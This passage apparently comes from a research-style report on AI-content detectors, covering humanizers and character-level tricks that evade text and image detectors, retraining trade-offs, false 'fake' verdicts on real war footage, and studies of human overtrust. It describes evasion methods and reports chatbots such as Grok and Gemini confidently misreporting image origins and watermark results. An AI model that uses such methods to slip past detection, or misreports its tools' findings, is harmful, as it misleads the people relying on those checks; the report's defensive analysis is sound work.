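The last row shows what would happen if every AI user had a humanizer as effective against this detector as the one in the abstract study was against Pangram 3.2. With a 1% FPR, nearly three-quarters of the accused would be innocent. With an FPR of 1 in 10,000, almost none of the accused would be innocent, and the main problem would be that 966 of the 1,000 AI essays get through.

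Evasion also makes a clean result less reassuring. If a detector catches 90% of AI-made essays, about 1% of the essays that pass are AI-made, and if it catches only 30%, about 7% are. An honest student who points to a clean score in her defense has weaker evidence than she would if nobody used humanizers.

### Retraining on humanized text

Detector makers reply that they can train their software to recognize humanized text. Masrour and colleagues did this with humanized text that made up less than 1% of their training data. They humanized both human and AI essays and kept the label "human" on the human ones, so that the detector would learn to ignore the rewriting and classify the original text. Detection of humanized AI essays rose from 73.07% to 97.47%. The researchers also trained a humanizer specifically to fool the new detector, but the detector still caught 93.2% of its output.

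But retraining also raised the false positive rate, from 0.27% to 3.40%. If all 1,000 AI essays in the example were humanized, the retrained detector would catch 244 more of them and wrongly flag about 280 more honest students. Precision would fall from 96.8% to 76.1%. Much of the gain seems to have come from the detector flagging more text of all kinds. When the researchers set both versions to a false positive rate of 5%, the original caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the retrained one caught 98.3%.

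*Humanized but Still True?* describes a similar trade-off. A general-purpose model called Jev distinguished human texts from humanized ones better than three research detectors did, with an AUROC of 0.864, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 24% of the human texts as AI-generated.

Pangram promises never to release an update that catches more AI text by misclassifying more human writing. Its retrained commercial model caught 93.66% of humanized text in the company's tests, somewhat less than the research version. Pangram has had to keep updating its detector to catch humanized text. When it released version 3.2, it reported a detection rate on its internal collection of humanized text four times that of version 3. Since a detection rate can't exceed 100%, version 3 must have missed at least three-quarters of that collection. Version 3.2 still missed nearly all the humanized abstracts.

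The latest figures are much better. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. If both that rate and the company's reported false positive rate of 0.0041% held for student essays, neither the selection effect nor the drawbacks of retraining would matter much. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019, which is consistent with the company's false positive rate but also with a true rate of up to about one in 3,300.

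The detection rate on humanized text comes from Pangram's own benchmark, and vendors tend to win their own benchmarks. Edwin Thomas's post for GPTZero, *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, reports a test on 1,000 texts from at least 12 paraphrasing tools. GPTZero caught 93.5% of them, Originality.ai 57.3% and Pangram's version 3 50.2%. In Pangram's test about a year earlier, GPTZero had caught about a third. The products changed between the two tests, but each company probably also trains its detector on the humanizers it knows best. GPTZero's post gives no false positive rate for the comparison, so readers can't tell whether GPTZero also flagged more human writing than the other detectors.

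### The same alterations applied to human writing

Researchers who study evasion usually alter only the AI texts and compare them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi (*Attacking Only Half the Data*, 2026) altered both. They tested nine open research detectors on 1,440 human and 720 AI texts, setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of unaltered human writing. They then applied 11 kinds of alteration to every text and kept the thresholds fixed. The table shows five of these alterations, with Binoculars as an example detector.

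| Alteration | AI texts Binoculars caught | Human texts Binoculars flagged | Highest share of human texts any detector flagged | Did cleaning reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1% | 1% | |
| Invisible characters | 80% | 62% | 98% | Yes |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 16% | 0% | 71% | Mostly |
| Extra spaces | 62% | 0% | 1% | Almost entirely |
| Synonyms | 30% | 0% | 1% | No |
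| AI paraphrase | 68% | 14% | 20% | No |

Invisible characters change the text that a detector processes without changing how the page looks to a reader. One detector, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the words, flagged 98% of human texts containing these characters as AI-written, and all 1,440 in a second collection. Two trained classifiers flagged almost none of the human texts with invisible characters, but they also caught almost none of the AI texts.

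If only the AI texts had been altered, the probability-based detector would have seemed to improve, with its AUROC rising from 0.75 to nearly 1, because the altered texts were easy to distinguish from normal human writing. When both human and AI texts were altered, its AUROC was 0.58, not much better than chance. When Shill and Nandi used a larger language model in another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, the detector became slightly better on unaltered text, but the share of human texts with invisible characters that it flagged as AI rose from 2% to 99.9%.

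Software can clean a text before scoring it. Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the affected documents exactly and lowered the worst false positive rate from 98.5% to 1%. Every detector returned to at least 90% of its normal detection rate after extra spaces were removed, and to at least 86% after look-alike letters were converted. The conversion has to be selective, since a much longer list of look-alikes made four of the nine detectors flag more unaltered human writing. Cleaning can't undo synonyms or paraphrasing, because nothing in the new wording shows what it replaced. The detector in *IdeaLens*, which cleans text first, was likewise unaffected by changes to characters, while paraphrasing hurt it most.

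An honest text could therefore look AI-made because of how someone formatted or handled it. Copying text from a web page can bring in invisible characters, and anyone with access to a file could add them to incriminate its author. Accidental insertions are probably much sparser than those in the test, which left hardly any three-character sequence intact. Everyday changes such as misspellings, capital letters and new paragraph breaks never pushed a detector's false positive rate above 2%. Rewording was riskier, and one detector flagged 37% of human texts after software had translated them into another language and back.

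Shill and Nandi didn't test Pangram, GPTZero or any other commercial detectors, and some of these may already clean their input. A school that doesn't know whether its detector does this can clean a flagged text itself and run it again.

Image detectors are vulnerable to similar tampering. Researchers showed more than a decade ago that changes too small for people to see can make image classifiers err. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025), such changes cut one AI-image classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to 44.7%. It passed most of the fakes as real and labeled about 17% of the altered real photographs AI-made. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to nearly 0% for three detectors that rely on how well a generative model can reconstruct an image. The attackers in these tests could study the detector's inner workings, which commercial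 vendors usually keep secret. Secrecy may not be enough protection, because *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports that fakes altered to fool one detector also fooled others built on the same principle.

### Why an arbiter gives people more reason to evade

People have little reason to disguise a text if nothing happens when a detector flags it. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, build a mathematical model around this point. Each writer decides how much of the work to give to an AI and how much to alter the result, and tries to maximize

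quality of the text − penalty if flagged − cost of doing the work oneself − cost of altering the text

Under the model's assumptions, altering a text costs more than any improvement in quality is worth, so nobody does it without a penalty. With a penalty, anyone whose text would be flagged has a reason to alter it if doing so costs less than the penalty, even someone who wrote every word themselves.

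If a school treats a detector as the arbiter, every flagged student receives the full penalty. Suppose that penalty is failing the course, which does a student 100 points of harm. A flag then does 100 points of harm whether or not she used AI. Now suppose the school uses the detector only for screening, and its follow-up inquiry correctly identifies 80% of flagged AI users and wrongly condemns 5% of flagged honest students. A flag then does an average of 80 points of harm to an AI user and 5 to an honest student, plus an unpleasant interview.

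Screening therefore removes nearly all of the honest student's reason to alter her work, but only a fifth of the AI user's. To reduce the AI user's reason further, the school would have to investigate some unflagged essays too. If it investigated a quarter of them, getting past the detector would save an AI user only 60, because she might still face the inquiry. If it asked every student to explain her essay, an AI user would gain nothing by using a humanizer.

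Penalizing writers when a detector flags their text can also lead them to use AI more. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that this happens for certain writers under some conditions. To avoid the penalty, a writer may remove the features that make AI text detectable. If those features also made the text worse, the edited version may be good enough that she has AI do more of the work.

How often people respond this way is uncertain. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that words in scientific abstracts have more often surged and then declined since language models became popular, which would fit authors cutting words that readers associate with AI. But in an experiment in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers who knew that their work would go through an AI detector relied on a chatbot about as much as those who didn't, and their style was no different, though the warning was probably less frightening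 than the threat of a failing grade. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that researchers understand evasion methods increasingly well but still lack long-term evidence that detection drives people to use them.

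## When real photos, videos and recordings are declared fake

When a detector wrongly labels an authentic photograph as AI-generated, anyone who wants others to doubt the photograph can use that result. Someone runs a contested picture through a free detector, or asks a chatbot about it, and posts the answer as proof that the picture is fake. Other people repeat the claim, and any correction comes later, if it comes at all.

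### A war photograph from October 2023

Days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli government posted a photograph of what it said was a baby's burnt corpse. The commentator Ben Shapiro shared it on 12 October. PetaPixel's *App That Claims to Identify AI Images Embroiled in Israel Hamas Argument* (2023) reports that the political provocateur Jackson Hinkle reposted it the same day with a screenshot from the free detector AI or Not that read "This image is generated by AI." Critics then accused Israel of spreading AI propaganda. A Community Note, a correction that X users write and vote on, repeated the claim and later disappeared, according to Poynter (2023).

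404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at UC Berkeley, found no sign that AI had made the photograph. His finding did not establish what the photograph showed, which PetaPixel notes nobody could confirm. Even a perfect detector could not have settled whether Hamas had beheaded 40 babies, a claim then circulating without public evidence. According to Poynter, most of the misleading images that fact-checkers debunked in the war were real footage from other countries or earlier years, all of which a perfect detector would have labeled authentic.

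### The Netanyahu café video

A much larger case followed in March 2026, during the US and Israeli war with Iran. Iranian state media and sympathetic accounts were spreading rumors that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was dead. On 12 March he gave a press briefing, and a blurry frame from it seemed to show six fingers on one hand. PolitiFact concluded that the sixth finger was probably part of his palm in odd light, and pointed to the full recording, in which he talks with reporters over a video link. Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless labeled the footage AI-generated and cited the six fingers, as Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*

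On 15 March Netanyahu posted a clip of himself ordering coffee at a café near Jerusalem and showing his hands to the camera. Users responded with detector scores. One post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?*, said the video was "78.9% likely" to be AI-generated. Another showed a score of 96.9% from Hive, according to *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). Grok's reply to one user began "Yes, 100% sure", according to NDTV.

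The next day Tasnim, a news agency run by Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, published an article declaring the video fake. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip* that the article included a screenshot of a detector result from X.

The video was authentic, and the best evidence for this came from outside the video. The café had posted its own photos and videos of the visit. A receipt that some users had read as dated 2024 clearly shows 2026 in sharper footage, as verification expert Tal Hagin told Nilsson-Julien. BOOM, the Indian outlet that published Chowdhury's article, also sent the clip to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by the human rights group WITNESS. Three independent teams examined it with several kinds of detector, including ones for lip movement, face swaps and motion patterns, and judged it very likely authentic.

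Some of the experts' tools also found anomalies, such as irregular pixels around the coffee cup. The teams attributed these to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and the blurred background and smooth skin to a phone's portrait mode. Blachez and colleagues suspect that Hive's detector erred because of a filter or light edit that blurred the background. Hive didn't answer their questions. X users who saw only a screenshot of the score couldn't compare several tools or look for other causes of an anomaly, as the experts could.

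Netanyahu posted a third video on 16 March, this time outdoors. A Community Note labelled it fake because his ring was missing from some frames, which Chowdhury attributes to compression or dropped frames. Chowdhury writes that the more evidence Netanyahu produced, the less people believed him. This impression comes from posts on X, where committed doubters may be the most active, so it doesn't measure what the public thought.

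### Choosing the detector that gives the right answer

A posted screenshot doesn't show how many other detectors the person tried first. A test by Blachez and colleagues at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, suggests how much this matters. In April and May 2026 they collected 15 authentic photographs related to the Iran war from outlets such as Reuters and the Associated Press. They then had chatbots make two edited versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a change that altered its meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship. The table shows how many images each of five detectors labeled AI-generated in each set of 15.

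| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | – |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(NewsGuard gives two conflicting figures for Hive on the heavily altered images.)

The five detectors wrongly flagged authentic photographs in 10 of 75 checks, or 13%. But someone who wanted a flag and tried all five detectors would have got one for at least six of the 15 photographs (40%), and perhaps for as many as ten (67%).

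A flag from ScamAI was also weak evidence. It flagged 12 of the heavily altered images and six of the authentic ones, so a flag would only double the odds that someone had altered the picture. A flag from AI or Not would raise them fifteenfold. These are rough estimates from very few images. War photographs may be an especially hard test. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that they often have the unusual lighting, high contrast and blur that can make a real image look synthetic.

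The flags on lightly edited photographs are less clearly errors. ScamAI's co-founder defended them by saying that even a minor AI enhancement leaves a trace, which his company's model is meant to flag. But a reader who sees "AI-generated" under a picture of a bombed street is likely to conclude that the bombing never happened, even if AI was only used to brighten the picture.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

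The same version of a trained image detector will normally give the same file the same score, whereas a chatbot generates a reply in words. It may analyze the picture, search the web, call a separate detection tool, or use only some of these, and the reply often doesn't make clear which. Grok's answer about the café video was based on the claims that a prime minister wouldn't discuss military operations over coffee in public and that no outlet had reported the event. Such arguments about plausibility are particularly unreliable for breaking news, because a search will find little coverage of a real event in its first hours.

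A chatbot can also discredit a photograph without calling it AI-made. On 2 August 2025 Omar al-Qattaa, a photojournalist for the news agency AFP, photographed Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. When users asked Grok where the picture came from, Grok misidentified it as a picture of Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, from October 2018. The reply spread widely, and people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photograph, of disinformation. AFP knew the true origin because its own photographer had taken the picture, and its reporters spoke to the girl's mother.

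In *Grok, is that Gaza?*, an article for AFP, Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) found that correcting the chatbot had no lasting effect. Grok eventually produced a reply that acknowledged the error, but the next day it placed the photograph in Yemen again. They also tried Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, which made the same mistake even though Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles. Checking one chatbot's answer against the other would therefore have made a user more confident in the wrong location.

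The same week, Grok misidentified an Associated Press photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza as an image from Iraq in 2014, and social media posts repeated the claim, as Dirga (2025) reports in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*. The reply that DW quotes gave an exact date, 10 August, and a location near Sinjar mountain, the kind of details that make an answer look researched.

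Even a chatbot with access to a reliable tool can misreport its result. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check the picture for Google's SynthID watermark. According to The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026), the first reply was that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the image, and The Intercept published a story on that basis. The reply in a second test described the image as "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID. The third reply was that SynthID showed the image was not made with Google's AI.

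Evidence that doesn't depend on a detector shows that this image was doctored. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was composed. Levy Armstrong's attorney, who was present, said she hadn't cried, and the White House described its picture as a meme. It is still unknown whether Google's tools were used to doctor it, because The Intercept couldn't determine whether the first answer was a false positive or the third had missed a watermark.

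*Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) describes a more systematic fault that turned up in July. When Schenk uploaded a genuine picture and then an AI-generated one to Gemini in the same chat, it gave the second picture the same result as the first. The same thing happened when he reversed the order. Anyone who checked a known fake and then a real photograph would have got a false positive for the photograph, with an on-screen message suggesting that Gemini had consulted the watermark detector both times. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem, and his own tests appeared to confirm this.

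Chatbots also disagree with each other. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini correctly rejected it and Microsoft's Copilot cited insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). But the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, sometimes even after it had published articles on them.

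### What a missing watermark leaves open

A missing watermark is weak evidence that something is real, and the limits of each checker make it weaker. According to Schenk, Gemini recognized only content from Google's own AI as of July 2026. OpenAI had begun adding SynthID to its images in May, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*, but people had to use a separate OpenAI website to check for its version. Gemini could therefore miss the SynthID watermark in a fake made with ChatGPT.

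Suppose that half of 1,000 contested images are AI-made, and that 40% of the fakes carry a watermark that the checker can read. The check finds 200 fakes. Of the other 800 images, 300 are fake, so an image without a detected watermark still has a 37.5% chance of being AI-made. That is lower than the original 50%, but far from showing that the image is authentic. Lin and colleagues warn that platforms could mislead people in the same way if they label some AI content and users trust everything unlabeled.

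Clean detector scores deserve the same caution. Sightengine flagged none of NewsGuard's authentic photographs, but it also failed to flag 10 of the 15 photographs that AI had altered to change their meaning.

A positive watermark result can mislead too. In October 2026 Google updated its detector after Full Fact found that it had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, though an aide could have used an AI editing tool without telling them. Even a correct label can mislead, because "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a real one that someone has touched up.

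### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes* (2019) for what a person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. This gain grows as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, because the claim of fakery becomes more believable. Warning people about deepfakes can therefore also help liars.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal or misstatement, and some then saw a response from the politician falsely dismissing the story as misinformation. Some of these denials stressed how hard it is to know what is true, while others blamed the politician's opponents. Both kinds left the politician with more support than an apology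 or silence did. The denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce general trust in the media.

The reassuring result for video may not last, because the experiments came before generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3, which can produce realistic video in minutes. People who have seen such clips may find it easier to believe that a damaging video is fake.

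A false detector verdict could plausibly increase the liar's dividend, because a score seems to come from a neutral machine, while a denial comes from someone with an obvious interest. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, told Chowdhury that machine verification feels more objective than human judgment and so creates false confidence. But the experiments by Schiff and her colleagues tested denials without a detector's score behind them, so they don't measure how much a score adds.

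The real cases can't show whether false detector scores change minds. In March 2026 the rumor about six fingers came before the scores for the café video, and many of the people who shared those scores may already have believed it. Hagin observed that when users learned that one piece of their evidence was wrong, they moved on to the next. If that was typical, Hive's 96.9% may have changed few minds and mainly given believers something to post. A proper test would show the same authentic video to three groups, giving one only a denial, another a denial and a false score, and the third both of these and a later correction.

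People who don't appear in a recording can also benefit from claiming it is fake. Netanyahu wanted people to believe his video, but Iranian state media gained from calling it fake.

### How listeners judge real speech

If doubt is spreading, people should be rejecting more genuine recordings than they used to, and the results in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) fit this. Müller and Choong ran an online game in which players heard a clip in English, labeled it real or fake, and then learned the answer. About half the clips were genuine, and the rest came from 138 systems that generate or convert speech. The study collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players and used the same game as a 2021 study.

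| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real clips that listeners labeled real | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Fake clips that listeners labeled fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy of a trained detector | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Listeners in 2026 called 36% of the genuine clips fake, up from 27%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more skeptical but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis, which the figures only partly support. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer. Real and fake speech must also have become harder to tell apart in the game. That isn't surprising, since players caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial generators. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the overall share of "fake" answers would have risen only from about 50% to 54%.

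Two of the three collections that supplied the genuine recordings in 2026 did not exist in 2021, so some of the drop may be due to the clips and not the listeners. The players were volunteers who skewed young, and they knew that many of the clips were fake. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. The study is a good reason to worry about trust in recordings, but it doesn't show what caused the change or test whether false detector verdicts contributed.

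Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of short lesson in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to identify fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. Some earlier lessons had made people worse at recognizing real images, so both effects are worth testing for.

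### How fact-checkers use detectors

Without a detector, people often rely on their unaided eyes and ears, which are less accurate. Müller and Choong cite an analysis of 56 studies in which people's overall accuracy at recognizing deepfakes was 55.5%. The detector in their game was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players, although its developers had trained it partly on public data that may resemble the test clips. The false claim that Netanyahu had a sixth finger began with people looking at a blurry frame, not with a detector. There is also a lot to check, with AI-generated false content now making up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact examines, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

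Detection tools can also be fast. On 3 January 2026, after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, a sharp image of guards escorting him to a plane spread around the world. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* reports that journalists in a European Broadcasting Union network used SynthID to show that the image was AI-made, hours before the White House released a real photograph of him in custody. They also found visual errors, including physically impossible features of the aircraft. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that in July the fact-checking site Snopes identified a SynthID watermark in a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, and that the watermark had survived repeated screenshots.

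Classifiers that don't look for a watermark can also help, usually alongside other evidence. EDMO BELUX reports that when Farid judged another image from October 2023 "almost certainly AI-generated", he cited his models' results and an adult's misshapen arm. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) cites two detectors that gave at least a 99% likelihood of AI-generated content. The fact-checkers also found the original picture, from June 2025, in which Trump is alone, so the evidence against the photo doesn't consist only of detector scores.

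ZeroGPT's chief executive recommends combining detector results with checks of the source, a reverse image search, the file's metadata and its publication history. Hagin adds that the standard of proof should depend on the claim. It takes much more evidence to show that a video on an official government account is AI-made than to show the same of a random TikTok clip. That fits Bayes' rule, since the official video is less likely to be fake to begin with.

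WITNESS's Rapid Response Force has also begun helping human rights groups verify conflict footage before anyone disputes it, because the groups expect opponents to call any damaging evidence AI-generated. They then have an answer ready when the accusation comes. But it took three expert teams to assess one clip of a prime minister buying coffee, and few contested recordings will get that much attention.

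## Why people defer to a detector, and when they do not

Overtrust means relying on a tool's verdict more than its accuracy warrants. A teacher who fails a student because of a detector that is right 70% of the time is overtrusting it, but a teacher who believes a detector that is almost never wrong about her students' work is not. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a verdict they should have accepted.

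People may trust detectors too much for at least three reasons. First, a figure like 95% looks like a measurement. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), a paper on explaining detectors' verdicts, gives the hypothetical example of a professor who sees "95% AI" and immediately accuses the student. Second, people usually can't check the verdict, because nothing in the essay or photograph proves its origin. Third, a verdict lets an official share responsibility for a decision or shift it to the software. A dean who follows a false flag can blame the product, but would be personally at fault for overruling a correct one.

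### People who saw a deepfake detector's prediction

In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked people to watch ten-second videos of unknown actors and say how confident they were that each was a deepfake. Participants knew that half the videos were fake. After each answer, they saw a leading detection model's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake, and could revise their answer.

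Participants recruited for the study were right 66% of the time before they saw the model's prediction and 73% afterward. The model alone was right about 80% of the same videos, so they would have done better by copying it. But they adjusted their answer in only 24% of trials and switched between "real" and "fake" in 12%. A reanalysis, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), also found that people with the model's help left useful information in the videos unused.

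On average, people underused the model. Its predictions made their answers 10.4% more accurate when it was right, and 2.7% less accurate when it was wrong or undecided. But its predictions misled people much more on two additional videos, deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which it gave a 2% and an 8% chance of being fake. After participants saw these predictions, the share who recognized the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the Putin video fell from 70% to 55%. At least 39% of those who had been right about the Kim video therefore abandoned the right answer.

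These participants could consider whether Kim speaks English or would say such a thing, whereas the model analyzed only faces. Groh and colleagues suspect that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, while these videos had altered lip movements. In both cases, though, the model had labeled a fake as real, and people may react differently when software labels someone's genuine material as fake.

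Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested how people respond when a detector's verdicts are no better than chance. Their 390 American participants judged images of faces with help from two fictitious AI systems. The researchers told them that one system wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%. In fact, both systems were right about half of the real faces and half of the synthetic ones.

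Participants called about 71% of the faces real when the verdict was "real" and about 42% when it was "synthetic". Both sets contained the same mix of faces, so uninformative verdicts apparently shifted people's answers by nearly 30 percentage points. Yet participants rated their trust in each system below 4 on a seven-point scale. People may say they distrust a detector and still follow it when they have little other evidence.

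The advertised error rates made surprisingly little difference. Average trust was 3.75 for the system with the 3% rate and 3.62 for the one with the 30% rate. Participants who had not read about the harms of deepfakes followed "synthetic" verdicts more often from the 3% system than from the 30% system (59% against 53%), but those who had read about them followed the 3% system's less often (57% against 63%). A vendor that publishes its false positive rate can't assume that users will give its flags the right weight.

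Zhou and colleagues also conclude that people believe "real" verdicts more readily than "synthetic" ones, but their experiment can't establish this because nobody judged the faces without the detector's help. If people would have called about 56% of the faces real without it, the two kinds of verdict influenced them about equally.

Some evidence suggests that people also rely on AI advice about text. In a laboratory experiment by Fu and Hanaki (2024), students trying to spot AI-generated fake news relied more on ChatGPT's advice than on advice from their peers.

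### Accusing a stranger of lying

Lie-detection experiments show how people behave when accepting a verdict means accusing someone, although the parallel with AI detectors is imperfect because the experiments concern whether a statement is true, not how it was produced. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), 2,040 people each judged one statement about a stranger's weekend plans. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the person who wrote the statement a bonus. The judges earned a bonus for judging correctly.

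One group judged without the algorithm, a second automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time, and a third could buy that verdict for five pence. The counts below are calculated from the published accusation and accuracy rates.

| | Honest authors accused, of 255 | Liars accused, of 255 | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 58 (23%) | 40 (16%) | 46% |
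| Verdict shown to everyone | 61 (24%) | 94 (37%) | 56% |
| Verdict for sale | 79 (31%) | 83 (33%) | 51% |
| Algorithm alone | 120 (47%) | 206 (81%) | 67% |

Showing every judge the algorithm's verdict more than doubled the number of liars caught and barely changed the number of honest authors accused. The judges accepted 87% of the algorithm's "truth" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. Their caution made them less accurate than the algorithm, but they accused about half as many honest authors as it would have.

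About 31% of the third group bought the verdict. These people were much less cautious, and 85% of them made the accusation when the verdict was "lie". Honest authors were worse off in the third group than when people judged alone, although the difference is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

To test whether the offer had simply attracted people who like accusing others, von Schenk and colleagues let a fourth group request the verdict but never delivered it. Those who requested it accused 28% of authors, compared with 21% among those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A general eagerness to accuse therefore can't explain most of the 85%.

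The researchers suggest that the algorithm let people shift accountability for the accusation onto it, but they did not test this. Judges' expected guilt over a wrong accusation did not predict whether they asked for the algorithm's verdict, but their belief that it would outperform them did. The judges were anonymous and had nobody to answer to. An official who has to defend a decision to parents or lawyers has more reason to shift accountability, so the experiment may understate this motive.

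Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people discounted accusations of lying they would have done well to accept. Their 373 participants read accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, alongside verdicts from an invented AI that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Each verdict appeared on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants answered on an identical one.

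On a 100-point scale, participants' answers averaged 19 points closer to "truth" than the AI's "lie" verdicts, but only 5 points closer to "lie" than its "truth" verdicts. Departing from the verdicts made participants less accurate. With the better AI's help, they reached an AUROC of 0.76, while that AI alone scored 0.90. People who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts.

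The paper's other main finding, that people departed further from more confident verdicts, is weaker than it sounds. If someone always moves the slider halfway from the middle to the AI's position, she ends up 5 points away from a verdict 10 points from the middle, and 20 points away from a verdict 40 points from the middle. She departs further from the more confident verdict even though it persuaded her more. This effect can't explain why people discounted accusations so much more than "truth" verdicts.

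### What makes an accusation persuasive

What people expect before they see a verdict may partly explain why these findings differ. Truth-default theory, which both lie-detection papers invoke, holds that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This assumption led to mistakes in experiments where half the statements were lies, but it is sensible where lying is rare. If one person in ten lies and an AI correctly classifies 89% of liars and 89% of honest people, only 47% of those it accuses are liars, so it would be reasonable to discount its accusations.

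Who consults the detector matters for the same reason. A teacher who pastes an essay into a detector is often already suspicious, so she no longer assumes the student is honest. She is more like the judges who bought the verdict than like a teacher whose grading software scores every essay. Her suspicion may be well founded, in which case the flag deserves more weight. But if the stilted phrases that raised the score also made her suspicious, she may count the same evidence twice.

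The consequences of accusing someone could also make people cautious. That can't be the whole explanation, because Loconte and colleagues told participants nothing about consequences for the people they judged, and participants still discounted accusations. The consequences also vary widely outside the laboratory. An anonymous user who calls a politician's video fake on social media risks almost nothing, while an instructor who accuses a student may face an appeal.

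Many people who work with detectors say they are wary of them. *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools* (2025) describes earlier research in which some teachers considered the tools efficient and objective and others doubted them. In *The Verification Crisis* (2026), disinformation experts rated the effectiveness of technical detection at about 3.4 out of 7, and the paper attributes this to detectors' hidden workings. Given how Zhou and colleagues' distrustful participants behaved, such answers don't establish that these people would reject a detector's flag. None of these experiments tested teachers grading a real student's essay with a detector's score in front of them.

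### How well people judge without a detector

A person's own judgment is often a poor substitute for a detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people recognized AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, about the same as chance. In other work it cites, training raised accuracy on AI text to only about 55%. However, people who use language models for writing every day identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy and pointed to specific signs. Most teachers and editors who rely on a hunch would therefore make far more mistakes than the best text detectors do on ordinary, unedited AI prose.

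Educators may rely on intuition instead of a detector. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators described using intuition to spot students' AI use, partly because some considered detectors fallible, and three described using detectors. Nobody knows how often such intuition is wrong, while a detector's error rate can be measured. However, a teacher who knows a student's earlier work has information that no detector gets from a single essay.

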